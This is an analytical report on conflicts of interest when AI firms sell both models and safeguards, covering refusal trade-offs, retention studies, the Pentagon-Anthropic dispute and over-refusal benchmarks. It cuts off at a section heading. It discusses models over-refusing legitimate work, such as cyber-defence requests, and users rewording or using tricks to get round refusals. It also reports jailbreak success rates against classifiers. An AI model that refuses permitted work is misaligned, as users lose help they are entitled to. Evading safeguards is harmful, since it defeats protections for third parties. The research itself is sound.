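# Conflicts of interest when firms sell both AI capabilities and safeguards

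## Selling models and safeguards: two kinds of error and the seller's incentives

Several companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) models also sell products that limit what those models do. Most of the models are large language models, which write text and computer code on request and increasingly carry out whole tasks on their own. A safeguard is anything that limits the harmful use of such a model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for instructions on making a nerve agent. They also add filters that screen requests and answers, and they monitor traffic for signs of misuse. Some offer testing tools that customers can use to attack their own systems and find weak points. Buyers compare results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test requests. Some benchmarks count the harmful requests that a model answers, while others count the harmless requests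 that it refuses. Companies that sell AI publish some of these benchmarks.

A company in both lines of business has a say in how much safety is enough, and its income depends on the answer. The main worry is that this pushes models towards permissiveness, a readiness to answer sensitive requests. But refusals do harm too, and a company that sells protection can also gain by making the danger look worse than it is. The combination is common among the largest firms:

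- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the models behind it, and supplies filters to other developers, among them the free ones it announced in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). In March 2026 OpenAI said it would buy Promptfoo, a maker of testing tools.
- Google sells its Gemini models and a filter, and the filter's product page, Google Cloud's *Model Armor*, lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's models among those it protects.
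- Amazon sells its own Nova models and charges separately for Guardrails, a filter that also works with models from OpenAI and Google, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, a price list from Amazon's cloud division.
- Microsoft sells access to models through its Foundry platform, with a content filter for which it may bill separately.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models, supplies its own filters with them and publishes research on how well the filters work.

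### Conflict of interest

Medicine has dealt with conflicts of interest for longer, and its definition applies well to these firms. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest affects anyone's judgement. Finding one is "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional", so saying that these firms have a conflict of interest does not imply that they are dishonest.

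The National Academies give three reasons for not relying on judgments about motives or the quality of decisions: outsiders can rarely establish a motive, people competent to assess a decision may be able to do so only after the damage is done, and many decisions are close calls for which anyone could give respectable reasons. All three apply to AI filters. Where to set a filter is nearly always a close call, and the company keeps most of the records that would show whether the setting was right.

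The National Academies also distinguish a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which two legitimate duties conflict. For example, a nurse might ask a chatbot which dose of a drug is fatal, and so might someone who intends to use that dose. A developer that has to choose one policy for both faces a conflict of obligation, as would a charity in its place. The company also has a conflict of interest, because its revenue varies with the policy it chooses.

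### False refusals and missed harms

A safeguard makes two kinds of error. A false refusal is a legitimate request that goes unanswered, and a missed harm is a harmful request that gets an answer. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that go unanswered, and the missed-harm rate is the share of harmful requests that get an answer. Over-refusal is a model's habit of declining or uselessly deflecting requests it should have answered. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of stacked defences, counts a false refusal whether a filter blocked the request or the model declined it, because the difference doesn't matter to the user.

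False refusals can be harmful as well as annoying. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness in AI, notes that refusing can cause harm in some high-risk situations or when the system refuses selectively. It also notes that filters often misfire on German text. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research arm, complains that restrictive models delay security teams during an attack while the attackers work without such limits.

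Most filters are classifiers, smaller AI models that estimate how likely a request or answer is to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter flags everything that scores above it. Google's filter has three settings, ranging from "High", which flags only near-certain violations, to "Low and above", which flags anything with even a slight sign of one. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* warns that the more sensitive settings produce more false alarms, and advises customers to start at "High" or "Medium and above" to avoid blocking legitimate users. It says the most sensitive setting may suit a few high-stakes categories, such as attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions.

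The threshold forces a trade-off because harmless and harmful requests overlap. An engineer trying to repair a software flaw and a thief trying to exploit it may ask much the same question. A lower threshold stops more thieves but also more engineers, while a higher one lets more of both through. Anthropic was open about making this trade-off with Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the company knows are probably benign but blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Blocked requests went to a weaker model instead of being refused outright, which made the blocks less disruptive to users. According to Anthropic, these safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

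All this holds for a fixed safeguard, but a better one can reduce both errors because it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for two generations of the same kind of filter. The older one cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%, but it raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38% and the computing required by 23.7%. Its successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic and required about 1% more computing. It was also harder to break, and testers found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours of attacks. A bad safeguard can increase one error without reducing the other. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, an instruction that primed the model to refuse raised false refusals from 8 to 39 per hundred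 harmless requests without blocking any more harmful ones.

Outsiders can have trouble telling whether a classifier has improved or its threshold has shifted. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The company checked that the classifier still "generally" caught harmful content, but did not publish alongside the 85% figure how often it missed such content. The new classifier probably does distinguish harmful from harmless requests better, since Anthropic rewrote its rules in detail and consulted outside experts. But the published figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came from better discrimination and how much from a more lenient threshold.

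### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm is considering loosening its filter. On a given amount of traffic, the looser setting would cut false refusals from 500 to 100 and raise missed harms from 5 to 20. Each false refusal costs the firm $2 in lost business and the user $3 in lost help. Each missed harm costs society $1,000, of which the firm bears 5%, or $50, through lawsuits and departing customers.

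| Effect of loosening | Firm | Society, including the firm and its users |
|---|---|---|
| 400 fewer false refusals | gains $800 | gains $2,000 |
| 15 more missed harms | loses $750 | loses $15,000 |
| Net | gains $50 | loses $13,000 |

So the firm loosens its safeguards. Its staff can reach that decision without being reckless or dishonest if they count only the costs the firm itself pays.

The firm's decision reverses once its share of the harm is large enough. Loosening earns it $800 but costs it its share of $15,000, so it breaks even at a share of about 5.3%. At 6%, the harm would cost the firm $900, more than it gains from loosening, so it would keep the strict setting. At 10%, the harm would cost it $1,500, nearly twice the gain. Anything that moves the cost of harm back to the seller, such as liability law or a reputation that suffers quickly, raises this share.

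However, making the firm bear a larger share of the harm does not always bring its choice closer to society's. If each missed harm costs $100 instead of $1,000, as it might with rude language, society gains $2,000 from the looser filter and loses $1,500, so loosening is right. But a firm that bore the whole cost of the harm would not loosen the filter, because it would lose $1,500 to gain $800. The firm does not count the user's $3, so its incentives can also lead to over-refusal.

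### Four incentives

The first incentive, as in the example, is to be permissive, because refusals lose sales. A paying customer sees a false refusal at once, whereas a missed harm usually falls on a stranger, later, and may never be traced back to the model that helped. The launch of Fable 5 is evidence against any simple version of this claim, since Anthropic blocked a great deal that customers wanted. OpenAI likewise says in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* that it often starts a launch with stricter policies and adjusts them later, and that in some recent launches it spent up to 16% of its total compute on safety reasoning. A careful company might start strict and loosen its policies as it learns where the real risks lie, but a company under pressure from its customers might do the same, so the sequence alone is not enough to show which explanation is right.

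Sellers also have reason to choose the measure that makes their product look best. A filter that catches 80 of 100 harmful requests sounds strong, but if the model would have refused 70 of those 80 anyway, the filter adds only ten. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested four widely used filters on harmful requests in eight categories. Taken together, the filters caught requests the model refused anyway 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as requests it answered, depending on the category. Individual filters varied widely. For violence and weapons, the ratio was 17 for Llama Guard 3 and close to 1 for another filter. A seller who knows this can quote an accurate catch rate without revealing how much the filter overlaps with the model's own refusals. Selection can also affect which questions are studied at all. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss,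 Moure and colleagues (2025) counted 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability and found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on testing and training before release. They argue that the firms best placed to see what goes wrong after release have economic and reputational reasons to underplay it.

A third temptation is to leave protection out of the basic product and charge extra for it. The sums look small so far. On AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list, a million tokens of input (a token is a piece of text of about four characters) cost $5.50 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.07 with the smaller of OpenAI's safeguard models, little more than 1% as much. Prices have also fallen. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80% cut for content filters. Google gives away the first two million tokens a month and charges $0.10 per million after that.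 At such prices, a filter is probably worth more to a cloud company for keeping customers than for the income it brings in. Optional protection has another weakness, even at low prices. A bank will pay to stop its chatbot from leaking customers' data, but it has much less reason to pay for a filter that protects people it will never deal with. Microsoft, for one, lets customers turn content filtering off on some deployments.

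The last incentive works in the opposite direction, encouraging sellers to overstate danger in order to sell protection. Buyers can seldom see the attacks that a safeguard prevented, so they rely on the seller's account of the threats. Cisco sells security products, so it gains when attackers look formidable, though Bianco's complaint about refusals may still be sound. True warnings can also be profitable, which makes exaggeration hard to prove. A firm that raises alarm can still be permissive with its own models, describing AI in general or its rivals' models as dangerous and its own as well guarded.

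### The case for joint supply

Barring model makers from supplying safeguards would reduce protection a good deal, because the maker knows the model best and outsiders can't get some of that knowledge. Anthropic's newer filter, for example, begins with a probe, a classifier that takes very little compute and works on the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A vendor that sees only the text going in and out cannot build one. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on the system, reports that the probes and the other new techniques together made it 40 times cheaper to run than a baseline version. Lower running costs matter for safety because somebody will want to switch off an expensive safeguard.

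The maker can also build protection in from the start. OpenAI gave this as its reason for buying Promptfoo, saying that customers find problems earlier when testing is part of the platform they build on. A company that serves the model also sees traffic that no single customer sees. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that serious misuse may run across many sessions and accounts. To detect it, Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with Fable 5, which many customers in regulated industries found hard to accept. Anthropic then redesigned the system with more than a hundred of them. The data can now stay in the customer's own storage, and warnings go to the customer's own staff, without requiring review by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic does not charge for this. The redesign can be read as making the safeguard good enough for banks to use, or as letting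 the people it monitors help rewrite it, and both readings seem fair.

A firm with a reputation for safety to protect bears a larger share of the harm than lawsuits alone would impose. In the worked example, raising that share by less than one percentage point was enough to change the decision. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, reported that Anthropic had won business customers partly because they believed its models had stronger guardrails, and that some observers suspected OpenAI of releasing its free safeguards to reduce that advantage. If so, competition was pushing both companies towards more protection.

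A firm's reputation suffers only when its failures come to light, though, and the firm holds most of the evidence. Strauss and colleagues point out that only AI companies have the logs of how people use their models and the reports of what went wrong, which makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to verify safety claims. The case for joint supply is therefore much stronger for building safeguards than for evaluating them. Access to a model's internals is an excellent reason to let its maker design the filter, but no reason to let the maker also choose the test, run it and decide which results to publish.

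## What a refusal costs the company that sells the model

The worry that AI companies will make their models too permissive rests on the claim that refusals lose them business. The companies could check this by using their own records to see whether customers whose requests are refused are more likely to cancel. Outsiders don't have those records, so they have studied votes, old chat logs and the reactions of volunteers.

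Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request, see answers from two AI models and vote for the better one or call a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these contests, using a classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers to sort the rest. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Ethical refusals, in which the model declined on grounds such as safety or legality, won 8% of the time, and only 4% when the rival model gave an ordinary answer. Refusals for lack of information or ability won 16% of the time.

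A vote for a rival's answer doesn't mean the company has lost a customer, since the voter gives up nothing by casting it. In Pasch's regression, which controls for the competing models and the length of their answers, the win rate of ethical refusals is still 37 percentage points lower. But the regression does not control for what people asked, and people whose requests draw refusals may differ from other users. Ethical refusals were also rare, at 2.7% of answers. A model that refused at that rate would lose about one percentage point from its overall win rate (2.7% of 37), so a developer that wanted a higher ranking would gain a little by refusing less.

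*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from the same site, now called LMArena, to estimate how refusals affect market shares. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones, but they also gave better answers and held larger shares. Refusing more often still hurt them somewhat, because it let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. These shares are estimates from a statistical model of votes, not sales figures. If they are roughly right, a seller gains most from permissiveness when its model is otherwise worse than its competitors'.

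### Whether users leave

A company could measure how many users leave because of refusals by making its model refuse at random, but it would then have to answer some dangerous requests on purpose. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used existing chat logs instead. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, ten conversations in the logs contain an identically worded request for a cartoon episode in which the heroine of *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. GPT-4 Turbo refused it nine times and answered it once. If only chance separates the refusals from the answers, comparing what the users did next is almost as good as an experiment.

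Kireyev measured whether the user sent another message after the model's first response, using 354,127 conversations with 15 models from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. An AI judge marked each first response as a refusal or not. Kireyev then kept only the requests to which OpenAI's moderation tool gave at least a slight risk score, because refusals occur among those requests.

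Exact duplicates are too scarce to support the whole analysis, so Kireyev also compared requests that were merely similar. Software turned each request into 1,024 numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. One version of the analysis paired refused requests with answered ones that had similar numbers and risk scores. The main version used every risky conversation. For this, Kireyev trained one predictor to estimate the chance that a request would draw a refusal, and another to estimate the chance that the user would continue after an answer. The calculation then has two steps:

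1. For each refused conversation, take what the user did (1 for continuing, 0 for leaving), subtract the predicted chance of continuing after an answer, and average the results.
2. Do the same for the answered conversations, weighting each by its odds of refusal, and subtract this average from the one in step 1.

In one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, the predictor estimated a 29% chance that the user would have continued if the model had answered. The user left, so that conversation counted as −0.29. Step 2 corrects for the predictor's errors on the kinds of requests that the model tends to refuse.

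With a model called Koala 13B, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted gap was only 3 points. The adjustment shrinks the gap because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model does.

Some models appear in more than one sample of conversations, so there are 19 combinations of model and sample. Of these, 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. WildChat supplied two kinds of sample, one from its general traffic and one with extra risky requests.

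| Model | Sample | Effect of a refusal on the chance of another message (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, extra risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, extra risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna 33B | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, extra risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
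| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, extra risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala 13B | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, extra risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, extra risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama 13B (no safety training) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
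| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, extra risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven of the 13 cases, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by about 3 to 17 points. In the other six, the interval includes zero. GPT-4o appears twice with quite different effects, so the effect depends on the users as well as the model.

The seven drops are proportionally larger than they look, because many users would have stopped after one answer anyway. Kireyev's check on labelling errors implies that refusals in these cases prevented between 24% and 51% of the follow-up messages that users would have sent after an answer.

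But users may also send a follow-up message when they are dissatisfied. Among non-blank messages sent after a refusal, 58% repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% used tricks to try to get round the refusal. Such persistence explains the odd positive figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank. A blank message made the model try again, and it often produced what it had just refused. Kireyev therefore treats the measured losses as a minimum estimate of how much satisfied use was lost.

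It is unclear how much of this applies to a company selling AI in late 2026. The logs run from 2023 to mid-2025, and the newest model in the table, GPT-4.1 mini, shows almost no effect. Both collections come from free sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. These users had no subscription to cancel, and leaving one conversation is a much smaller step than giving up a product. The results cover only risky requests in English, and the matching may have missed something, such as a phrase that both provokes refusals and is typical of unusual users. The strictest models are the hardest to measure because they leave too few answers for a good comparison. Llama 2 13B, for example, refused 68% of risky requests.

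### How the model refuses

Experiments suggest that part of the cost comes from the way a model refuses. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) reports on 599 people who each rated 18 prepared responses. Some responses were correct and some were false, and most participants also saw two or four refusals. Participants were happiest with the correct answers. They preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

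Explaining refusals helped when they were rare. When two of 18 responses were refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. The reasons given were missing or conflicting information, so the result may not hold for refusals on safety grounds, which Pasch's voters disliked more.

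In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how 480 participants reacted to safety refusals. Participants responded best to "partial compliance", a general answer without details anyone could act on. It cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. A seller can thus reduce the cost of refusing without answering more harmful requests.

Partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, is deliberately vague and gives no sign that the model is holding back, so someone with a legitimate question may get a useless answer without realising it. That is still over-refusal, but the user is less likely to complain. Anthropic's practice of passing blocked Fable 5 requests to a weaker model seems better for these users because they get a real attempt at an answer.

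### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A large customer can negotiate the seller's rules before it buys, and the US Department of Defense did so with Anthropic. Most of the facts here come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The rules for military users were already looser than those for commercial customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

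In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. The Pentagon thought the restrictions unnecessary because military policy and legislation already covered these matters, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

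The demand soon extended to the whole industry. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use. On 24 February he told Anthropic's leaders that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and gave them three days to agree, but they refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk. Appeals judges noted in an April order, reprinted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that the Pentagon had also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic.

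The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see directly how the military used Claude. The government version of Claude had a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

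Claude did refuse some government requests elsewhere. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version, which mistakenly refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and the judge found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency was unhappy with the outcome. Anthropic did lose a customer, but over a contract term that it defended on principle.

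Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one on 25 September. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The court thus counted restrictions in the model against Anthropic as well as those in the contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that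 a supplier that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of danger the law was meant to cover.

That is the latest ruling. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court probably would.

Estimates of the damage vary. Judge Lin wrote that the government's actions threatened to cripple Anthropic. In April the Washington court, declining to suspend the designation, had described "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", as quoted by MeriTalk. The judges were assessing different things, since Lin was also considering the wider bans. Some of the loss came through third parties. Contractors could not use Claude on defence work, and Canadian Lawyer reported that companies planned to stop using it for government work generally to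 avoid trouble.

This is better evidence of pressure towards permissiveness than any of the user studies, because the Pentagon wanted permission for uses that Anthropic had deliberately excluded, not the correction of mistakes. It got most of what it asked for before Anthropic stopped conceding. A supplier with a weaker product might have conceded everything. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract after imposing the penalties. But few customers resemble the Pentagon, since an ordinary buyer can take its money elsewhere but cannot forbid other companies to deal with the seller. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the September ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If that is right, the case will affect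 other suppliers' contracts too.

### Lawsuits, cautious buyers and reputation

Answering too readily also costs money. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits, some from families. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

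Lawsuits raise the share of the harm that the firm bears, but more for some kinds of harm than for others. Many of the alleged victims were ChatGPT users, and their families know that the chatbot was involved. Harm to strangers is much harder to trace to a chatbot, so liability should make companies more careful with vulnerable users than with requests that endanger other people.

Refusals can attract some business buyers and put off others. Nolan reports that Anthropic won corporate customers partly through its reputation for strong guardrails, which suggests that some will pay for restraint. Kireyev points to other buyers, including companion apps and role-play sites, that buy access to a model whose refusals they cannot adjust and may lose a user each time it refuses. A seller can serve both groups by offering adjustable filters, as Google does, but then the level of protection is set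 by the buyer, which also has customers to keep.

A reputation for restraint can also deter buyers, as when limits that reassure a bank gave the Pentagon a reason to doubt Anthropic as a supplier. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges suggested that the government's lack of trust in Anthropic and the unpredictability of AI tools were together enough to justify the supply-risk designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

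### Mistaken refusals and justified ones

Commercial pressure would do mostly good if customers objected only to mistaken refusals, since a company could satisfy them without answering anything harmful. In Pasch's data, OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds, and many of those requests were for things like jokes or help with cheating in video games. This suggests that much of the voters' displeasure was probably justified.

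But voters gave models little credit for refusing even when the models had good reason to. Refusals of flagged requests won 11% of their contests, while other refusals won 7%. The flag is a crude guide to whether a refusal was justified, since it covers some legal violent and sexual material. Refusals of requests flagged as illicit won 15%, still far below the 36% for ordinary answers.

Zheng and colleagues studied the same question by giving participants a motive for each request. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes either to put in a light-hearted book or to offend people. Participants preferred a full answer whichever motive they were given. They were playing a role, so the result is weak evidence of how many real users mean harm, but it suggests that a model gets higher satisfaction scores when it helps those who do.

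There is therefore fairly strong evidence that customers push companies to make fewer mistaken refusals, but weaker evidence that they push for permissiveness. Users seem to dislike justified refusals, but none of these studies links that dislike to lost revenue, and the one well-documented loss of contracts involves a customer with unusual powers.

The two pressures are hard to separate in practice, because votes, satisfaction scores and follow-up messages do not show whether a refusal was mistaken or justified. Kireyev warns that someone could use the *RAW* method to increase engagement by making a model refuse fewer harmful requests. A company that wants fewer complaints can improve its classifier or loosen the threshold, and loosening the threshold takes much less work.

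## Over-refusal benchmarks published by companies that sell AI

Distinguishing mistaken refusals from justified ones requires deciding in advance which requests a model should answer. Over-refusal benchmarks are lists of such requests. University researchers built the early ones, but companies that sell AI now publish them too, including Scale AI and EdgeRunner AI, which both make products for the US military.

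### The academic benchmarks

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill time at an airport or build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. Meta's Llama 2, run with its default instructions, refused 38% of them outright and another 22% in part. It declined to say where to buy a can of Coke. After this and other criticism, Meta removed the default instructions, and without them the model refused 14% outright. Refusing to say where to buy a soft drink protects nobody, so a benchmark that leads a company to fix this helps users.

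XSTest also has 200 harmful questions, most of which differ from a harmless one by only a few words. It includes them because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless questions alone. In testing, an early model from the French company Mistral came close to answering everything. It refused fewer than 1% of the harmless questions outright, but it also complied with the most dangerous questions.

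By 2024 strong models could answer nearly all of the 250 questions, and writing new ones by hand was slow. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the work. One language model wrote harmful requests and then rewrote each as several harmless requests that sounded similar. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe, which left 80,000 requests. Because models refuse very few ordinary requests, the researchers also picked out a harder set of about 1,000 that at least three large or recent models had refused. This set is good for comparing models but bad for estimating how often a user will meet a refusal, because it contains only requests that several models had already refused.

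Cui and colleagues had a panel of models vote on which requests were harmless. They left Claude 3 Opus off the panel because it was too conservative and agreed less often with the other models. A stricter panel would have produced a different benchmark. They estimate that at most about 2% of the requests that passed the vote were harmful.

They also added 600 harmful requests as a check. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). Other researchers still test for both errors, refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) used both kinds of request to distinguish models that had got better at refusing harmful requests from models that refused more requests of both kinds. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark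 of biology requests, measures both errors for a similar reason.

### What Scale AI sells and who owns it

Scale AI became known for labelling the data that developers use to train models. Its customers included all the major developers, such as Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). It has since moved into AI applications and services, with a focus on government, as its then chief executive explained in Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). Faisal's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (2026) reported that in December 2026 the company cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves the big AI developers.

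Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, reports that the Pentagon can buy labelled military imagery from Scale, along with a platform on which officials can adapt, test and deploy models on classified networks, and Donovan, an AI tool for analysts and commanders. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the agreement's spending limit from $100 million to $500 million. According to OODA Loop, Scale also works on Thunderforge, a programme that brings AI into military planning. Scale therefore helps make models more capable, sells a platform for testing them and publishes benchmarks that rank them.

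Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025 for $14.3 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the shares carry no votes and that Scale said it would remain independent. But Scale's co-founder and chairman, Alexandr Wang, is also Meta's chief AI officer, and Meta is one of Scale's customers, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026).

A finding that models refuse too much could help Scale by making an adaptable model more attractive to government buyers. The Pentagon was already in dispute with Anthropic at the time over limits on military use. The finding could also create demand for labelled examples for training models not to make this mistake. But Scale has reason not to annoy the developers whose models it tests, because some of them are its customers.

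### Refusals in a student cyber-defence contest

In March 2026 Scale published *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study of how often three AI models refused 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In the competition, teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, 43.8% of those for system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% of those for malware analysis, and none of those for reading through logs.

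The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of requests that indicated the work was authorised, for example by mentioning the contest or saying that the student was on the defending team, and 11.6% of those that didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such statements as a warning sign because attackers make them too. To check, they had the requests rewritten without the statements, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the comparison between different requests because the tasks stay the same, although rewriting can change more than the statement of authority.

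If the results are right, they support the complaint from Cisco's Bianco that refusals delay security teams during an attack. They matter more for an AI agent working alone, which may not be able to rephrase a refused request. But the study has several weaknesses, most of which make refusals look more common or less justified than they may have been.

The most serious problem is how the study detected refusals. Software searched each response for set phrases and counted a refusal if it found one. Some of the phrases, such as "I can't help", are sensible choices, but others, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", might well appear in a good answer about malware. If a model correctly told a student that a file was potentially malicious, the software would count that as a refusal. This error probably inflates the rates most for tasks like malware analysis and for requests that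 contain attack vocabulary, where the study reports the most refusals.

Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand and judged 35% of them to be refusals, while the software had flagged 50%. The software and the researchers agreed on 80% of the responses, which implies that about 35 of the 100 flagged responses were not refusals and that the software missed about five refusals. Campbell and colleagues accept that the published rates are probably too high but say the differences between kinds of request still hold. That would follow if the software made the same mistakes on every topic, which seems unlikely.

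In their paper, Campbell and colleagues define refusal broadly to include generic advice that avoids useful detail as well as outright refusals. In a post on Scale's website, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) describes the 12.2% as "outright refusal" and adds that the rate rises further once weak answers count. But according to the paper, the 12.2% already includes weak answers.

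Some of the striking percentages are based on few requests. The published figures imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained attack vocabulary. Only about ten of those also mentioned authorisation, and the study's highest rate, 50%, comes from that group. The paper gives no counts for each task, so the 43.8% for system hardening may also be based on few requests.

The three models also dated from 2024, which made them old by March 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%. The paper does not mention that Meta, whose model refused the fewest requests, owns nearly half of Scale.

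The study by Campbell and colleagues includes no harmful requests. It treats every request as legitimate because it came from the contest, but a model receives only the text. For example, Llama refused to write a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The student wanted it for a contest try-out, but an intruder could use the same program and tell the same story. Refusing the student was a mistake, but a policy of refusing such requests may not be, and a study of defenders alone can't show how many intruders the policy stops.

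### Pairing harmless requests with harmful ones

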